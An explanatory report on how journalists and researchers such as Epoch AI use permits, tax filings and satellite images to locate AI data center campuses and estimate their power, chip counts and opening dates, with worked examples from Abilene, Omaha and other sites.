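# Open-source intelligence on AI data center campuses: permits, filings and satellite images

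## What an AI campus looks like and what records it leaves

An AI campus is one data center building, or several close together, with their power and cooling plant, that a company uses mainly to run AI chips. In 2024 the computing equipment in the most powerful data centers used around 100 megawatts (MW), according to Pulitzer Center's *How To Investigate Data Centers’ Impacts* (2026), a toolkit for reporters. The largest American sites now approach or exceed 1,000 MW. Companies often keep their plans quiet for as long as they can, buying land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). But a campus needs permits, a great deal of electricity and usually a tax deal, and most data centers take 18 to 30 months to get from concept to operation. In that time outsiders can learn a lot from open-source intelligence, meaning findings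 drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as public records, company statements and commercial satellite images.

Several groups do this work. Research nonprofits such as Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large AI data centers, estimate how big each site is and when it will open. Paid data services such as Cleanview search permits and sell lists of the projects they find. Reporters use the same records to find out who is building in a town and what the project will consume. Environmental lawyers contest permits and the rules behind them. In Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center warned that running generators for longer would add to local air pollution. Residents go to the hearings and often form groups within days of an announcement.

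### The parts of a campus from above

The biggest buildings are the data halls, which hold the racks of servers. They have flat or gently sloping roofs, often white to reflect the sun, and a hall on its own could easily be mistaken for a distribution warehouse. The equipment around it shows the difference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst.

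AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building, on the roof or along the walls. The two common types are cooling towers, which stand in rectangular blocks with circular fan openings several feet across, and air-cooled chillers, which look like shipping containers with a grid of much smaller fans on top. Some sites, including xAI's Colossus in Memphis, have both. Telling them apart is important for estimating a site's power from its cooling, as Epoch AI does.

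Backup generators take over when the main supply fails. Most burn diesel, and from above they look like narrow, pale rectangles without fans, in a row beside the hall. The substation steps high-voltage electricity down for use on the site. In the United States it is easy to spot because it is an open gray lot with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and incoming power lines. In China and the Gulf states it may be inside its own building. Some campuses also have on-site generation, meaning power plants that supply them directly instead of through the public grid. These are often gas turbines, which are larger than the backup generators and have round exhaust stacks and square air intakes, all facing the same way.

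The test can miss AI data centers and wrongly flag other buildings. Amazon's standard data center building has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. A substation next door may serve a different customer. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that anyone can reliably find campuses from images alone, because the buildings are too generic. Epoch AI mostly finds campuses by following up on tips. After a news report of new Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

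### IT power, facility power and peak PUE

People describe the size of a campus in megawatts, and they do not always mean the same thing by it. IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. Facility power adds what cooling, lighting and electrical losses consume. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

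Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence for another figure. A campus with 100 MW of IT power would therefore need 120 MW in total at a PUE of 1.2, or 140 MW at 1.4. A "140 MW campus" in a press release with no further detail could have 140 MW of IT power or only 100 MW. IT power is the better guide to how many chips a site can run, while facility power is what the grid connection or on-site plant has to deliver.

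Companies more often publish an average PUE, calculated from energy use over a whole year. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days.

### From land purchase to operation

The steps and their order vary from project to project, and several steps usually run at the same time. Texas is a convenient example because The Texas Tribune (2026) has traced the state's records one by one.

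The first trace is the deed, which the county clerk keeps along with land surveys. Many county appraisal districts, which value property for tax, also let anyone look up an owner by address. These records are reliable for the location, but the owner's name may not be much help because the buyer is often a developer or a shell company. In *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Bloomberg reporter Michelle Ma gives "Deep Meadows Ventures LLC" as the sort of name to expect.

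If the land needs rezoning or a special permit, the developer applies to the city or county. The application goes into a zoning file, often with a site plan of the buildings, and the planning board or council announces a public hearing. Texas law lets officials discuss land purchases and some contract negotiations in private, but they should take the final vote in public. So meeting agendas are worth reading even when officials have signed NDAs.

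The developer also has to ask for electricity. An interconnection filing is a request or study for connecting a large user or a power plant to the grid. It would be the most direct evidence of a site's planned power if outsiders could read it, but in Texas they mostly can't, because the grid operator, ERCOT, treats data about single projects as private and publishes totals. In June 2026 ERCOT reported requests from data centers for 466,497 MW, more than five times the most power the grid has ever delivered. Energy experts told The Texas Tribune that much of this will probably never get built. Elsewhere the useful record may be a docket, which is a case file kept by the state commission that regulates utilities. These dockets cover power contracts, new lines and who pays for them, though many commissions let the parties keep the key terms confidential.

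Tax breaks also leave records. Thirty-eight states exempt data center developers from sales tax on equipment such as servers, according to the Associated Press guide *Data centers are transforming midterm elections. Here's how to cover them*. Cities and counties may add a tax abatement, an agreement to reduce a developer's taxes in return for investment or jobs. The signed agreement typically lists the promised jobs or spending, and the Texas comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, posts local agreements online. But readers need the name on an agreement to find it, and that name may again be a shell company's. Texas law keeps each project's sales tax savings secret.

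The air permit is often the most informative record. It authorizes a site to run equipment that pollutes the air, which includes nearly every backup generator and gas turbine. State and local agencies issue most of these permits, according to the federal Environmental Protection Agency's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. For example, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality issued a permit in December 2023 that names the owner, Amazon Data Services, and gives four street addresses on one lane in Loudoun County (Virginia DEQ, 2023). It lists 92 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, four of 0.75 MW and two temporary ones of 2 MW, with the manufacturer's model numbers.

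The 92 main generators add up to 230 MW. If Amazon sized them to carry the whole site, facility power is about 230 MW, and at a peak PUE of 1.2 the IT power would be about 190 MW. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand but is sometimes far below it, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. In that case the estimate would be too low, while any spare generators would make it too high. An air permit doesn't need to state which chips are inside or who rents them. Permit applications can contain much more detail than the permits, including blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages in a Texas permit database on OpenAI's Stargate project, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center.

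Construction leaves smaller records. Large building projects in Texas typically have to register with the Department of Licensing and Regulation, which reviews them for disability access, and the registration may give the owner, location and estimated cost. State environmental agencies issue permits for moving earth near waterways and for handling wastewater. Water supply is harder to trace. A site that draws on a river needs a water right, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, publishes those. A site on wells may report its pumping to a local groundwater district, if the area has one. A site on city water has an agreement with the utility, and outsiders usually have to file a public records request to learn anything about it. Utilities often resist these requests, citing the customer's privacy.

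A site continues to generate records once it is running, though more slowly. Under the 2023 Virginia permit, Amazon must test the emissions of 19 of its generators within 120 days of starting to connect them to the site's electrical system, then send the results to the state. These results provide some evidence of when the equipment arrived and started up. Texas surveys the monthly water use of data centers that consume at least 10 million gallons a year and releases the figures on request.

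### Why the records differ from place to place

Records available in one state may have no equivalent in another. Virginia publishes a running list of its data center air permits. The September 2026 version, Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), has more than 150 entries with dates, counties and site names. The Loudoun County permit appears there under four consecutive Amazon site codes, IAD-124 to IAD-127, which presumably correspond to the four addresses. Permit holders on the list can still have names that seem unrelated to data centers, such as Nova Mango Farms LLC. In Texas, researchers have to search the regulator's general databases, and backup generators may qualify for a "permit by rule", a standard authorization that involves no public comment.

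Virginia's openness has limits too. Its data centers hold permits for more than 13,000 backup generators, but these are minor permits that require no public hearing, which Virginia Conservation Network criticizes in *Data Center Siting & Transparency*. Anyone can read the permits, but often only after the state has issued them.

The records a campus leaves depend on the project. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so a campus outside city limits may never produce a zoning file, and the biggest AI projects increasingly choose such land. A developer that seeks no local tax break leaves no abatement records. A developer that builds its own gas plant leaves a larger air permit file than one that draws power from the grid.

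The order of events can also mislead. In September 2025 the EPA told companies that they could start building parts of a site unrelated to emissions before they had an air permit, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Issues Air Permit Guidance to Speed Data Center Projects* (2025). A formal rule allowing this was still only a proposal on October 1, 2026. Satellite images may therefore show foundations before there is any permit for them. Outside the United States there are often even fewer records, so analysts have to rely more on images.

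### Images, resolution and prices

Most images in this field are optical photographs, taken from satellites or aircraft in visible and near-infrared light. Their most important property is resolution, the width of ground covered by one pixel, so a smaller figure means more detail. People use the term "high resolution" loosely, so it is safer to ask for the figure. The Federation of American Scientists reserves the term for images sharper than one meter, while *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a Center for Progressive Reform training session for advocates, applies it to 10-meter images.

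Those 10-meter images are free and come from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites. According to specifications from the European Space Agency (ESA), the satellites pass over the same spot at the equator every five days. At this resolution, a data center with a footprint of 100,000 square meters fills about 1,000 pixels, enough to show its outline and the state of its roof. Cleared land is even easier to see. Trainers at the Center for Progressive Reform compared images of an Amazon site in Richmond County, North Carolina, from November 2024 and November 2025, and found that what looked like bare soil had replaced tree cover.

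Identifying equipment requires sharper images than Sentinel-2 provides. A large cooling-tower fan like those Epoch AI measured at a Google site in Omaha is 5.5 meters across, about half the width of a Sentinel-2 pixel. At 50-centimeter resolution the same fan spans 11 pixels, and at 30 centimeters about 18. The Federation of American Scientists puts the threshold for recognizing the main parts of a campus at 50 centimeters, and Epoch AI wants 30 or better for counting the small fans on a chiller. Even fairly large features can be ambiguous at 10 meters. At a data center site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, Sentinel-2 recorded a dark line inside the perimeter in October 2024, and a sharper image a month later showed that the line was a road under construction.

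An image is more useful with a developer's site plan laid over it. The trainers pin one corner of the plan that they can identify with confidence, such as the point where a property line meets a highway, then stretch the plan until its other features, such as a creek, line up with the same features in the image. They use the plan's scale bar as a check. Even before construction begins, the overlay shows roughly where each building will stand.

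Google Earth also has many sharp images for free, but the user cannot choose the date, and the newest may be many months old. Anyone who needs an image from a particular week has to buy one, either from an archive or by ordering a new one, which is called tasking. On SkyFi, an online reseller, the customer draws an area on a map and chooses a sensor, a maximum cloud cover and a range of dates. The satellite's operator then tries to take the picture within those dates. How soon it succeeds depends on clouds and the satellite's orbit.

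Image sellers charge by the square kilometer, but the minimum order often determines the bill. A campus of 1,000 acres covers about 4 square kilometers, and the smallest new order is 25 or more, so most of the area the customer pays for lies outside the campus. The table shows the smallest possible bill, based on two price lists: SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) and a January 2026 list from LandInfo, a more traditional reseller. Vantor and Airbus operate the satellites.

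| Seller | Resolution | Smallest archive order | Smallest new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyFi | 31–50 cm | $40 (5 km²) | $300 (25 km²) |
| SkyFi | 16–30 cm | $113–$175 (5 km²) | $750 (25 km²) |
| LandInfo, Vantor color | 50 cm | $375 (25 km²) | $625 (25 km²) |
| LandInfo, Vantor color | 30 cm | $638 (25 km²) | $813 (25 km²) |
| LandInfo, Airbus color | 30 cm | $563 (25 km²) | $3,250 (100 km²) |

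Rush orders and stricter limits on cloud cover cost extra. Bellingcat, an investigative group, says a new image ordered through SkyFi usually costs $200 to $750. At $750 each, monthly sharp images cost $9,000 a year, which is trivial for a hedge fund but a lot for a residents' group. So Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 to find out when land was cleared and buildings went up, and very sharp images to identify the cooling.

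Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they can take images at night and through cloud. SkyFi's prices for radar images start at $450. Thermal images record emitted heat and can show whether a turbine or generator is running, which ordinary photographs rarely do. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. A drone can get much closer, but Evan Simon, a reporter at the news outlet Floodlight, told GIJN that he had to earn a pilot's license, log practice hours and find a legal place to take off before flying one near an xAI power plant in Mississippi.

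## Abilene and Omaha: estimating power from cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity a computer chip uses becomes heat, which a campus has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. The size of the cooling equipment is therefore a clue to how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI has built its database of large AI campuses around this clue. An entry usually begins with a tip and ends with estimates of IT power, facility power, computing capacity and capital cost. The other three estimates mostly follow from IT power, so a mistake about the cooling equipment can affect the whole entry.

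### Finding a campus and dating its buildings

Epoch AI finds campuses through company announcements, news stories, social media posts, other organizations' databases and its own older list of AI chip clusters, which already included OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. It finds some by accident, as when it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while researching Meta's nearby Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. If a tip gives only a city or county, and images of the area aren't enough to locate the campus, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents with a precise address, such as permits.

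The database mostly covers campuses that began operating in 2024 or later. It includes planned campuses only after construction has begun, and only if the researchers see a significant chance of completion, so its coverage seldom extends more than two or three years ahead.

The researchers then have to work out when each building starts running. Their work on the Abilene campus is an example. The campus is the first in Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. A company called Crusoe built the eight buildings, and Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses there.

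The timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* starts with land clearing at the end of May 2024. A satellite image from September 26, 2025, showed many cars neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still stood around Building 2. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase, consisting of both buildings, was live and that Oracle had begun delivering server racks in June. The researchers thought three months was enough time to fill one building, so they marked Building 1 as fully operational from the date of the image. For Building 2, they chose December 24, the expected completion date in a state construction filing, and checked that later images were consistent with it.

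Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) was too optimistic about Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene. On April 17, 2026, it reported that an estimated four buildings were operating, with facility power of 0.6 GW. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in an image from March 24. But five days after the report, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which matches the IT power of only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and that of Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. The March image had shown fewer cars next to Buildings 3 and 4 than next to the first two, a hint that they weren't yet operating. Crews can spend weeks installing and starting up chips after they finish the outside of a building, and an ordinary satellite image doesn't show that work.

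Epoch AI's current startup date for Buildings 7 and 8, November 1, 2026, is based on a comparison with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked roughly the way Building 3 had looked the previous September. Epoch AI reasons that Building 3 started up about seven months after that, in April, and so estimates early November for Building 8. But its timeline now dates Building 3's startup to May 23, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to late November.

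### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

To turn cooling equipment into megawatts, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between a unit's visible features and its capacity. For an air-cooled chiller, the model needs the number of fans. Each chiller at Abilene has 24. A separate model covers cooling towers. Fan diameter and the floor space of the whole unit also go into these estimates. The researchers then use two formulas:

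IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The capacity of a cooling unit is the heat it can remove, in megawatts. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Epoch AI expects total cooling capacity to fall between IT power and facility power, so the cooling overhead should be between 1 and the peak PUE.

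A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides the best-documented test. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI also found a permit document that gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's rule of thumb is that 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts:

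144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by 1.2 MW, or about 0.6%. But the permit gives the water flow, and the heat removed also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. The rule of thumb assumes a drop of 10°F. If Google's towers cooled the water by 12°F, the same flow would remove 20% more heat, about 254 MW. The close match is good evidence that the model can recognize a tower's nominal size from above, but weaker evidence about how much heat the building produces.

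Converting cooling capacity to IT power is a bigger problem. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2 (Epoch AI's usual peak PUE for Google), 210.5 MW of cooling would imply between 175 and 210 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building on the site. The entry doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for extreme weather. An estimate based only on counting the fans and applying the formula would have been more than twice the published figure.

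### From 100 MW to a number of chips

IT power also makes it possible to estimate how many AI chips a campus holds:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum rated power of one AI chip. The server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its AI chips. It exceeds 1 because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. The IT overhead is all IT power divided by the power of the AI servers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14, after consulting experts and a reference design from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 B200 chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74.

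Abilene supplies realistic numbers for a worked example. Crusoe disclosed that each building has 50,000 chips, and the IT power of a building is 103 MW, so each chip accounts for 2,060 watts. About 1,180 watts of that is for the chip itself, and the rest is for everything that supports it. A site with 100 MW of IT power and the same equipment would therefore hold:

100,000,000 watts ÷ 2,060 watts ≈ 48,500 chips

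Chips vary a lot in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. (The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024.) The conversion uses the maximum number of 8-bit operations per second:

performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number in the second formula is half of what Nvidia's data sheet gives for an H100, because Nvidia's figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip some of its calculations, and most AI work doesn't use it. Epoch AI's totals for Abilene imply about 5.05 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. At that rate, the 48,500 chips in the example can perform about 2.45 × 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 124,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power,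 the site would cost $3.8 billion, including $2.6 billion for servers and networking.

Product names can cause large errors in chip counts. Strictly, a "GB200" is a module with two B200 chips, and a GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 36 such modules. Epoch AI has found that when a company mentions "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 B200s. Reading the phrase as 50,000 full racks would give 3.6 million chips.

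In most cases no one has disclosed which chips a building uses. Epoch AI then relies on its estimates of which chips the owner has been buying, and assumes they go into service one quarter after the sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, that suggests a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, called TPUs. This reasoning could be circular, because Epoch AI's figures for chips owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, come from its analysis of xAI's campuses. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the independent parts of its ownership data.

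Analysts can also estimate power from the number of chips. Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* lists the type of cooling as unknown, but gives 12,448 chips and 17 MW of IT power. Epoch AI considers chip-based estimates more trustworthy than those based on cooling, though the necessary information is harder to find.

The table shows how much the chip type matters, with figures from several of Epoch AI's entries scaled to 100 MW of IT power.

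| Campus or building | Chips, as Epoch AI estimates them | H100-equivalents per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, Building 1 (2024) | Older Google TPUs | 51,000 |
| xAI QTS Atlanta | Nvidia H100 and A100 | 67,000 |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 79,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 124,000 |
| Google Omaha, Building 3 (2026) | Newer Google TPUs | 141,000 |

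The two Omaha buildings have the same estimated IT power, but the newer one has almost three times the computing capacity. Epoch AI expects a fifth building there in 2028 to hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents, ten times as many as the first, on the same 79 MW of IT power.

### Six estimates for one building in Abilene

Where possible, Epoch AI compares several sources before settling on a figure. For one building at Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from the cooling and chip models. The published methodology gives the range but not the six values, though it is easy to get different numbers in this range from public information.

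Crusoe's 50,000 chips and 103 MW of IT power imply 144 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Dividing the campus's planned 1.2 GW by eight buildings gives 150 MW per building. The on-site gas plant suggests a higher number. Notes by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describe a January 2025 application for a 360.5 MW backup plant. If it was meant to power the first two buildings, that would be 180 MW for each, though it may well include spare turbines.

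Epoch AI chose 147 MW, well below the middle of the range, as the most trustworthy and consistent estimate. This figure implies a peak PUE of 1.43, which is plausible for a campus that uses air-cooled chillers in the Texas heat. It also fits well with the chip count, which Epoch AI trusts more than cooling equipment as evidence.

In September 2026, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with a combined 618 MW. That is exactly 103 MW per building, which gives some support to the IT power Crusoe had reported earlier. Oracle and Crusoe are partners and could both be quoting the same design figure, but Oracle would have little reason to give investors a number it knew was wrong. The 618 MW excludes cooling and electrical losses, so it can't be used to check the figure of 147 MW of facility power per building. All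 eight buildings would have 824 MW of IT power and about 1,180 MW of facility power.

### How large the errors are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs the unit, including its fan speed, which isn't visible in a still image. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, Epoch AI compared the model's results with another value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

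If the model estimates 100 MW for a new campus and its error stays within the range seen so far, the true figure is between about 85 and 130 MW. But there is reason to expect larger errors at new sites. The model was less accurate at first, and Epoch AI then tuned it, partly with the same reference data it now uses to report the errors. The range of 77% to 118% therefore describes how well the model fits campuses that helped tune it. A better test would be to publish estimates for new campuses and compare them with the true figures when those come out.

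Epoch AI's broader estimate is probably a safer guide. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW means between 71 and 140 MW. *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, from the Polish technology site PurePC, reported an earlier, slightly wider range of 66% to 150% with the same 80% confidence. In the launch announcement, Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025), researcher Ben Cottier spoke of "surprisingly narrow margins", but they are narrow mainly by comparison with having no estimate at all.

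The uncertainty is greater at some sites. For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists gives Epoch AI's range as about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is enough to show that Colossus is much larger than an ordinary data center, but it is too wide for a utility to use in planning a substation.

Opening dates have been harder to predict than power. When the database launched in November 2025, Epoch AI named five campuses that would likely pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. By late November 2026, three of them were above that level by its own figures: Amazon's New Carlisle, xAI's Colossus 2 and Abilene. Abilene was expected to reach 1 GW in July but reached it around November. The other two appear to have fallen short. Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta, was a borderline case expected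 to reach 1 GW in March, and it has 636 MW of IT power. Meta's Prometheus was expected to reach 1 GW in May, but it isn't among the top five campuses, so it has less than 473 MW of IT power.

### Fairwater and the Amazon problem

The largest known error in the cooling model occurred when Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. It mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water, which removes much more heat than a fan blowing dry air over a coil. Each large fan in Omaha corresponds to about 15 MW of cooling, so applying the tower model to dry equipment can greatly inflate the result.

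The researchers noticed the problem because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned what the units were and adjusted their methods. But this check only catches absurd answers. If the wrong model had given a figure 50% too high, it might have looked reasonable.

Epoch AI's model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans to count. Researchers have to rely on other evidence there, such as permits for backup generators, company statements or chip counts. This is a serious gap, since Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips and its New Carlisle campus has 1,037 MW of IT power, the most of any campus in the database. Epoch AI expects this building design to become less common as companies pack more power into each building.

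Permits have a weakness too, because they describe plans rather than progress on the site. For example, images revealed that construction on the second phase of Fairwater paused in January 2025, which the existing permits would not have shown.

### Can images reveal chips and power?

In late 2024, a year before Epoch AI launched the database, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. Both study how governments could oversee AI computing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they said it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image. The Federation agrees that images can't show the chips inside a building, but considers the images valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

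Epoch AI's results largely answer the objection about power. If the type of cooling is clear, a sharp image usually gives a useful estimate of IT power capacity, though Omaha shows the risk of relying on the image alone. Heim and Pilz, however, were talking about consumption, which differs from capacity. Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For Abilene, that would be about 700 to 940 MW.

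Researchers in a Harvard-led study faced the same limit on a national scale. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* describes how they used satellite images to list 403 large American data centers. They had to assume different operating scenarios to estimate the sites' electricity use in the year to April 2025, and their estimates ranged from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours.

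Heim and Pilz were mostly right about chips. In Omaha, nothing visible from above distinguishes a building with 40,000 H100-equivalents from one with 111,000. Those estimates differ because of Epoch AI's assumptions about which TPUs Google had available at the time. The chip count at Abilene came from Crusoe. At Meta's Prometheus, the researchers had assumed that five existing data centers and a large tent were part of the AI campus, until an industry expert told them otherwise in April 2026. The correction lowered the estimate of the campus's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Images also can't show who is renting the chips, which is often secret even when everything else about a site is known.

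Smaller AI sites are even harder to identify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines whether a country could hide AI chips from an international inspection system. It estimates that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW, so many existing buildings could house such a cluster. The special cooling that AI chips need might reveal it, but according to the report, a government could probably disguise the cooling fairly easily.

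Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic about somewhat larger sites. They say in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. This seems too confident for anyone working with public sources. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method to campuses of at least 50 to 100 MW, and Epoch AI warns that its database may be missing many sites under 100 MW. An intelligence agency with more images and informants could presumably do better.

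### How much of the world's AI computing the database covers

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the capacity of the campuses in the database with its estimate of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold, and both figures are uncertain.

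Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 campuses at launch, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or around 15% of the roughly 15 million that chipmakers had delivered. By late November 2026, the hub's coverage had grown to 96 campuses, some of them in other countries such as Malaysia. Together they had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

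Some coverage of the launch got the 15% figure backward. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly presented it as the share of AI computing that Epoch AI had found. But Jacobs, in TechSpot's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, described obscure facilities that no one had reported on, then said this "hidden subset" made up about 15% of AI computing. Readers could easily conclude that Epoch AI had located the other 85%, when that was the share it had not yet covered.

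Not all of that 85% was hidden. The early database left out every campus outside the United States and most older sites. Many of these were well known, but Epoch AI hadn't analyzed them. Outsiders also know more about who owns the world's AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. They also give the old 15% as the share of those chips that Epoch AI had located, but that figure dates from the launch and was based on a smaller total of 15 million H100-equivalents.

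### SemiAnalysis's paid model

The best-known commercial alternative, a model sold by the chip and AI infrastructure research firm SemiAnalysis, covers far more sites. It tracks more than 5,000 data centers and over 200 companies, with figures from 2017 onward and forecasts up to 2032. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the firm's analysts use property records, permits, public records requests, data on power use and frequent satellite images. Computer vision software helps them measure buildings and spot changes.

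The model also includes more ambitious estimates than Epoch AI's database. It estimates how much capacity OpenAI and Anthropic have at each building, and how much they use for training new models rather than running existing ones. It compares the megawatts each operator promised with what the operator delivered every quarter. The main customers are cloud companies, equipment makers and investors. They receive an Excel workbook, a year of quarterly updates and calls with the analysts.

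These extra details may be accurate, since SemiAnalysis can afford more analysts and images than a nonprofit, and its customers have good reason to complain about bad data. But its description of the model includes no error figures, and people who don't pay can't see the calculations. Epoch AI links to its calculations from each entry and publishes corrections such as the one for Abilene, so anyone can look for mistakes.

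SemiAnalysis releases some of its data to promote the model. *xAI's Colossus 2* says the company's data "called the Oracle deals many months ahead of the announcement". That would be impressive, since satellite images can't show deals of this kind. To judge the claim, an outsider would need the forecasts that SemiAnalysis sent its customers at the time, including the ones that turned out to be wrong.

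## Ajman and Amarillo: checking announced progress against images

Developers often announce progress on a campus, such as breaking ground or finishing a first phase, long before it opens. Permits can't confirm such claims, but a series of dated images often can. If an image from April shows bare ground and one from November shows a roof, the building went up between those two dates. The gap between clear images limits the precision, so with one clear image a month an analyst can date most visible changes to within a month or so.

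### Eight stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) divides construction into eight stages and illustrates most of them with images of a data center in Ajman, one of the United Arab Emirates.

| Stage | What an image shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare soil, fenced yards, storage units | What the builders intend to put there |
| Data hall planning | The outline of the site, first roads | Design work, which happens in offices |
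| Foundation work | A dark base layer, then pale concrete | Pipes and cables under the concrete |
| Steel framing | Thin metal lines above the foundation | Finished steel stored elsewhere |
| Roofing | A pale surface spreading over the frame | All later work inside |
| Cladding | Wall panels, if the camera is at an angle | Most of the walls, if the camera is overhead |
| HVAC, substations and cooling | Chillers, cooling towers, transformers | Equipment inside buildings |
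| Commissioning | Fewer trucks and cranes, more parked cars | Installation and testing of servers |

The stages overlap, especially in a long building, where crews may put up steel at one end before pouring concrete at the other. Analysts also have to interpret some vague shapes. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* treats two black outlines on the ground in Portugal as a sign that two buildings are going up. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, construction equipment and unfinished land around a building suggest the final phase of work.

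The interior is briefly visible during the foundation stage. According to the Federation, an image taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of server racks will stand, which could help analysts estimate capacity. An analyst who starts looking after the roof is on can see this layout only if someone took a sharp image at the right time.

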